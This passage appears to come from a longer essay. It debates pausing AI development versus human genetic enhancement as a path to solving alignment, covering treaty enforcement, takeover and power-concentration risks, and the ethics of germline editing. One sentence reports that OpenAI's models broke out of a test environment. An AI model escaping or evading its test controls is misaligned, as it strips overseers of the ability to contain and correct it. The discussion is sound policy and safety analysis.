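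A draft bill in Congress would let the US government require limits on how fast AI's capabilities grow. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes it as one of three major proposals, none of which is law. Most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start. Under the AI Futures Project's November forecasts, AI would probably have made human AI researchers unnecessary by then.

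### The case against slowing down

Mowshowitz quotes the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who doesn't believe superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful and therefore finds Plan A so implausible that he isn't sure where to start. Anyone who thinks superintelligence is distant or not very dangerous has little reason to accept the downsides of a slowdown, and Mowshowitz agrees that such people should oppose it.

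For people who expect powerful AI soon, the most obvious drawback of slowing down is losing what AI could have done in the meantime. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Plan A is meant to keep most of these benefits by letting AI reach the level of top experts, and Astral Codex Ten imagines cancer cures by 2035. A longer halt at a lower level of capability would give up many more of these benefits, although MIRI's treaty would still allow specialised AI for uses such as self-driving cars.

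Enforcement is a second problem. Each government could gain an advantage by secretly building AI more capable than the deal allows, even if both would be better off keeping to it. Enforcement might also fail even if nobody cheats on purpose. One commenter on Plan A imagines an Indian company publishing a vague paper about a training method that seems only to make its AI more pleasant to use, though academics suspect it also makes the AI more intelligent. By the time the small American regulator asks questions, companies elsewhere have copied the method, and nobody wants a diplomatic crisis over something so minor. The commenter doubts that rules about algorithms could slow progress by more than a factor of two, and thinks governments would be much better at controlling chips and factories.

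If so, Plan A's deal might slow software progress far less than planned while compute grew a hundredfold. Limits on hardware are easier to check, though better algorithms would still gradually make them less effective.

A slowdown also gives governments powers they could abuse. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would centralise AI infrastructure and require governments to track researchers. They argue that the present course is worse, because it might leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. They suggest narrow legal powers, openness and international oversight as safeguards.

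Plan A would let China catch up with the US nearly in compute and fully in algorithms. Forethought worries that if the deal then collapsed, China would be more likely to win the race that followed, which could end in a global dictatorship. Forethought still expects Plan A to reduce the risk of an AI takeover by more than it increases the risk of a global dictatorship.

The reply about concentrated power is strong if superintelligence would otherwise arrive within a few years. But a temporary power is easier to justify than one that lasts for decades, and a halt long enough for germline methods would keep some AI researchers under government monitoring for most of their careers.

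## Would more intelligent people make the outcome safer?

Suppose governments held AI back for 30 years, and a generation of far more intelligent people grew up in the meantime. Waiting for them would have been worthwhile only if they made superintelligence safer than ordinary researchers could have in the same 30 years.

### The argument from hard problems

tsvibt came to human enhancement from alignment research. Genetic Literacy Project's *Singularity crisis ahead?* (2026) reports that he spent seven years on the problem at MIRI, concluded that he wasn't smart enough to solve it, and now doubts that anybody is.

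Yudkowsky and Soares also think more intelligent people would make the outcome safer. *If Anyone Builds It* compares today's alignment researchers to alchemists, who kept believing they had found the secret of making gold because they couldn't tell real understanding from the feeling of it. It contrasts them with Einstein, who worked out general relativity from a few clues, long before satellite clocks made its effects obvious.

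tsvibt explains why this kind of foresight might help safety more than it helps AI development in general. People who want to build powerful AI of any kind can fail, learn from the failure and try again. People who want to build a safe superintelligence may get only one attempt, so they have to understand the problem before they test the answer.

The argument holds only if alignment is too hard for present researchers, even with decades to spare, but not for people a few standard deviations more intelligent. Progress must also be limited mainly by a lack of brilliant ideas, rather than by time, money or experiments. Higher IQ must bring better judgement, and the people who have it must want to work on alignment.

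To see how much the first assumption matters, suppose there is a 40% chance that ordinary researchers would solve alignment during the delay, a 20% chance that only enhanced researchers would, and a 40% chance that neither would. Enhancement could then raise the chance of success from 40% to 60% at most. Someone who expects researchers to learn most of what they need by studying successive AI models would make the 20% figure much smaller. One man's failure to find a solution in seven years is weak evidence against this view, since the field is young and small.

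The assumption about judgement is also doubtful. Nobody has shown that people with very high IQs are much better at noticing when they are fooling themselves. tsvibt accepts that wisdom and persistence may be harder to increase than IQ. In the *FAQ*, he hopes that if enough people use enhancement, some will happen to have those qualities too.

He also argues that if alignment proved too hard even for enhanced people, they might find ways to keep a ban in force, improve how society makes decisions or develop better enhancement methods. This makes his case stronger than if it relied on alignment alone, although brilliant ideas may help less in politics than in mathematics.

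### Would they build dangerous AI sooner?

Some of the new geniuses would work on AI capabilities. tsvibt answers this partly with a reversal test, a type of argument that Bostrom has used to defend enhancement. If making people less intelligent wouldn't reduce the danger, then making them more intelligent would increase it only if today's level happened to be the safest, which would be a strange coincidence. But someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast could reply that a less intelligent population would be safer, because it would build AI more slowly.

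Suppose that, at today's pace, solving alignment would take another 60 years and building dangerous AI would take 20. If enhanced people doubled the speed of both, alignment would take 30 years and dangerous AI ten. Dangerous AI would still come first, and ten years sooner than without enhancement. For alignment to be solved first, enhancement would have to speed up alignment research more than three times as much as capabilities research.

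tsvibt's own list of possible harms, *HIA and X-risk part 2*, gives reasons to fear the opposite. He doesn't believe all of them, but says that some give him real pause. Capabilities researchers can quickly see whether an idea works, divide the work among many people and combine a new training method with existing designs. In alignment, the most important problems may appear only in AI that doesn't exist yet, and newcomers have to understand why many earlier approaches failed before they can contribute. Capabilities research also pays better.

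Enhancement might help regulation even less. Regulating AI takes a lot of explaining and negotiating, mostly among people who wouldn't be enhanced, so AI researchers could get further ahead of the regulators.

tsvibt also separates large training runs that use proven ideas from theoretical work on new ones. Governments can find the data centres that large runs need, but a theorist may need only an ordinary computer. Enhancement would probably speed up the theoretical work more, because hard ideas are what hold it back. That could undermine a halt. In the earlier calculation for compute limits, raising the yearly gain from better algorithms from 1.25-fold to 1.5-fold cut the life of a thousandfold margin from 31 years to 17.

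On the other side, tsvibt expects sufficiently intelligent AI researchers to realise that they are building something lethal. Even those who didn't would find it harder to carry on if many obviously more capable people told them to stop.

Experience so far gives limited support to the hope that more intelligent people would make the outcome safer. Amodei and Altman have both discussed the dangers of AI in public while running companies that build it. A company that expects a rival to go ahead anyway has a reason to continue, and greater intelligence wouldn't remove that reason. In the comments on *HIA and X-risk part 2*, one reader estimates that about 11 million people have an IQ above 145, and observes that almost none of them are trying to reduce the risk from AI. Another reader thinks the number is much too high, but the argument would still hold with a few million. It suggests that high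 intelligence alone won't lead people to work on the problem, though it doesn't prove that these people lack judgement, since most of them have other careers and no obvious way to help.

Both the harm and the benefit of enhancement would take decades to appear. If companies automate AI research in the next few years and nobody stops them, children with altered genomes will grow up too late to speed up AI or make it safe. Under a long halt, the law would keep most enhanced people out of capabilities research, and the main danger would be secret or theoretical work. The worst case is a long timeline with no restrictions, in which the ablest people can work on capabilities or safety, whichever pays more. The objection is therefore a good reason to restrict AI first, as Yudkowsky and Soares propose, but a weaker reason to reject enhancement. tsvibt isn't certain either, but writes in *New cause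 area* that enhancement would probably be quite helpful.

### A few geniuses or a more intelligent population?

*HIA and X-risk part 2* suggests that alignment research would benefit mostly from extremely intelligent people, while capabilities research would also benefit from fairly intelligent ones. If so, whether more intelligence makes the outcome safer depends heavily on who gets the extra IQ points.

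The table compares two programmes in a population of one million births. One raises every child's IQ by five points. The other raises the IQ of 1,000 children by 50 points each, which nobody yet knows how to do. Both columns are based on the assumptions that IQ follows a normal distribution and that it varies as much among the enhanced children as among other people.

| Number of people with an IQ above | No enhancement | 5 points for everyone | 50 points for 1,000 children |
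|---|---|---|---|
| 145 | 1,350 | 3,830 | 1,980 |
| 160 | 32 | 123 | 284 |
| 175 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 48 |

The small programme adds a hundredth as many IQ points in total as the large one but produces about 30 times as many people above 175. The large programme adds about four times as many people above 145, many of whom would be well suited to jobs in AI companies. By the argument from hard problems, large gains in a few people look much more useful than small gains in many. The exact figures for the highest IQs are unreliable because IQ tests can't measure such rare ability well.

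A commenter on *New cause area* argues that the world already has plenty of good ideas and mostly fails to apply them, which would make average intelligence more important. Another says that the Lead Exposure Elimination Project, a charity that campaigns against lead poisoning, can raise IQ for less than a dollar a point. tsvibt replies that the programme is fantastic if that figure is right, but that lead can only be removed once, and that humanity still lacks many of the ideas it needs.

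Preventing lead poisoning is worth doing whatever happens with AI. But it would help with alignment only if small gains in intelligence improved politics or public judgement, and nobody has shown that five extra IQ points would do that.

### Would enhanced people share human values?

*If Anyone Builds It* describes humans as "pre-aligned". Modestly enhanced people would have the same kind of brain and emotions as everyone else, so Yudkowsky and Soares expect most of them to care about other people. They would also only need to be intelligent enough to design a safe superintelligence, not superintelligent themselves.

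Millidge (2025), in *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment*, argues that aligning enhanced humans seems harder than aligning AI. He imagines enhancement on the scale of today's AI industry. If each enhanced child cost $100,000, a trillion dollars a year would pay for ten million births, about as many as China has annually now. Society would soon depend on these people's decisions and would have to hope that they cared about everyone else.

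We already know that people want power and status, that some intelligent people are skilled deceivers, and that power tends to corrupt. Developers have far more control over AI, because they can copy a well-behaved model, pause it, restore an earlier version, retrain it and read much of its reasoning. Nobody can do these things to a person, and it takes about 20 years to find out how a change to the genome affects adult character. Each enhanced person would also be different, so success with one wouldn't guarantee success with the next. Millidge asks what a decent society could do with them if a tenth turned out to be brilliant sociopaths.

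He also doubts that human values depend on human biology. He thinks people learn most of their moral ideas from their culture and through language, and that language models can learn them the same way. Human values have also changed greatly over the centuries, so enhanced people might not keep ours.

The LessWrong reply *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future* first argues that if values depend on how a mind works and how it grows up, small changes to both should usually produce small changes in values. Enhanced children would still have families, go to school and join existing institutions, whereas developers build an AI system's mind largely from scratch.

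Enhancement would also be slower. Skull size limits brain size, and existing helpful genetic variants would limit the gains for at least the first few generations. Enhanced people would grow up in many different families and countries, so no single company would control them. Ordinary people would keep some economic value because raising another human costs much more than copying an AI system.

Millidge is right that developers can inspect and correct AI more easily than anyone can inspect and correct a person. But that control is far from complete, as OpenAI found when its models broke out of a test environment. And if a model has a hidden flaw, every copy has it too. A commenter on the reply thinks society could cope if 1% of enhanced people were psychopaths, because the other 99% would have good reason to stop them.

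The argument from similarity works best for a small group with moderate gains. It is less convincing for people 7 SDs above the mean, who would be further from the average person than anyone has ever been, and even less so if there were ten million more of them each year. The reply is that it would be very bad if enhanced people killed everyone else, but it would still matter that the future was human, though this would probably matter little to most of the people killed.

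Yudkowsky and Soares also worry about a power grab. They would start with visibly altruistic people, enhance them slowly and have them work in an institution with good incentives. That could work with adult volunteers, but germline methods are applied before anyone can observe a person's character, and the child might grow up to choose other work. *HIA and X-risk part 2* assumes that anyone could use enhancement, because tsvibt thinks that restricting it to morally good people would be impractical and ethically dubious. A plan that uses germline methods therefore has to rely on what free people decide to do 20 years later.

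### Who would bear the risks?

Unlike an adult, an embryo can't consent to an experimental treatment. Defenders of germline methods reply that parents already make many choices that shape their children. That reply is fairly good for embryo selection, since the selected child would otherwise not have existed. It is weaker for editing, because a mistake could harm a child who would otherwise have been healthy, and that child might pass the harm on to the next generation before anyone noticed.

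The Center for Genetics and Society's *The Social and Political Dangers of Human Germline Interventions* warns of irreversible harm to health, new forms of inequality and discrimination, and a new era of eugenics.

The concern that human enhancement could lead to eugenics has a historical basis. In the twentieth century, governments in several countries, some of them democracies, forcibly sterilised hundreds of thousands of people whom officials considered unfit. In the *FAQ*, tsvibt describes eugenics as an ideology in which those in power decide which traits are good. He wants parents to decide instead, and proposes independent auditors, rules against pressuring parents, and research to make genetic predictions work equally well for people of all ancestries.

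A critic in the discussion of *New cause area* accepts that tsvibt wants to avoid racism and coercion, but says that inventors don't control how others use their inventions. If Bulgarians embraced enhancement and Romanians banned it, the critic expects that Bulgarians would come to treat Romanians as inferior. tsvibt doubts that people would divide into clearly separate groups, because parents would choose different traits, and chance and upbringing would still make children differ greatly.

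Enhancement could create an unfair gap even without dividing people into two separate castes, which he may be right to think unlikely in the first few generations. If rich parents could buy 30 IQ points for their children years before anyone else could, the advantage might last long after the price fell. Public funding would help with that, but it can't prevent harms that show up only in middle age.

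Parents usually choose for their child's sake, but the AI argument for enhancement rests partly on the child's value as a future alignment researcher. tsvibt recognizes that this could lead to pressure on parents, and wants a "motivational firewall" so that nobody uses the good of humanity to justify it. The firewall might hold while enhancement is a minor cause with little money. But a government that believed its survival depended on having the best researchers would have a strong reason to overrule parents, and a developer's code of ethics wouldn't stop it.
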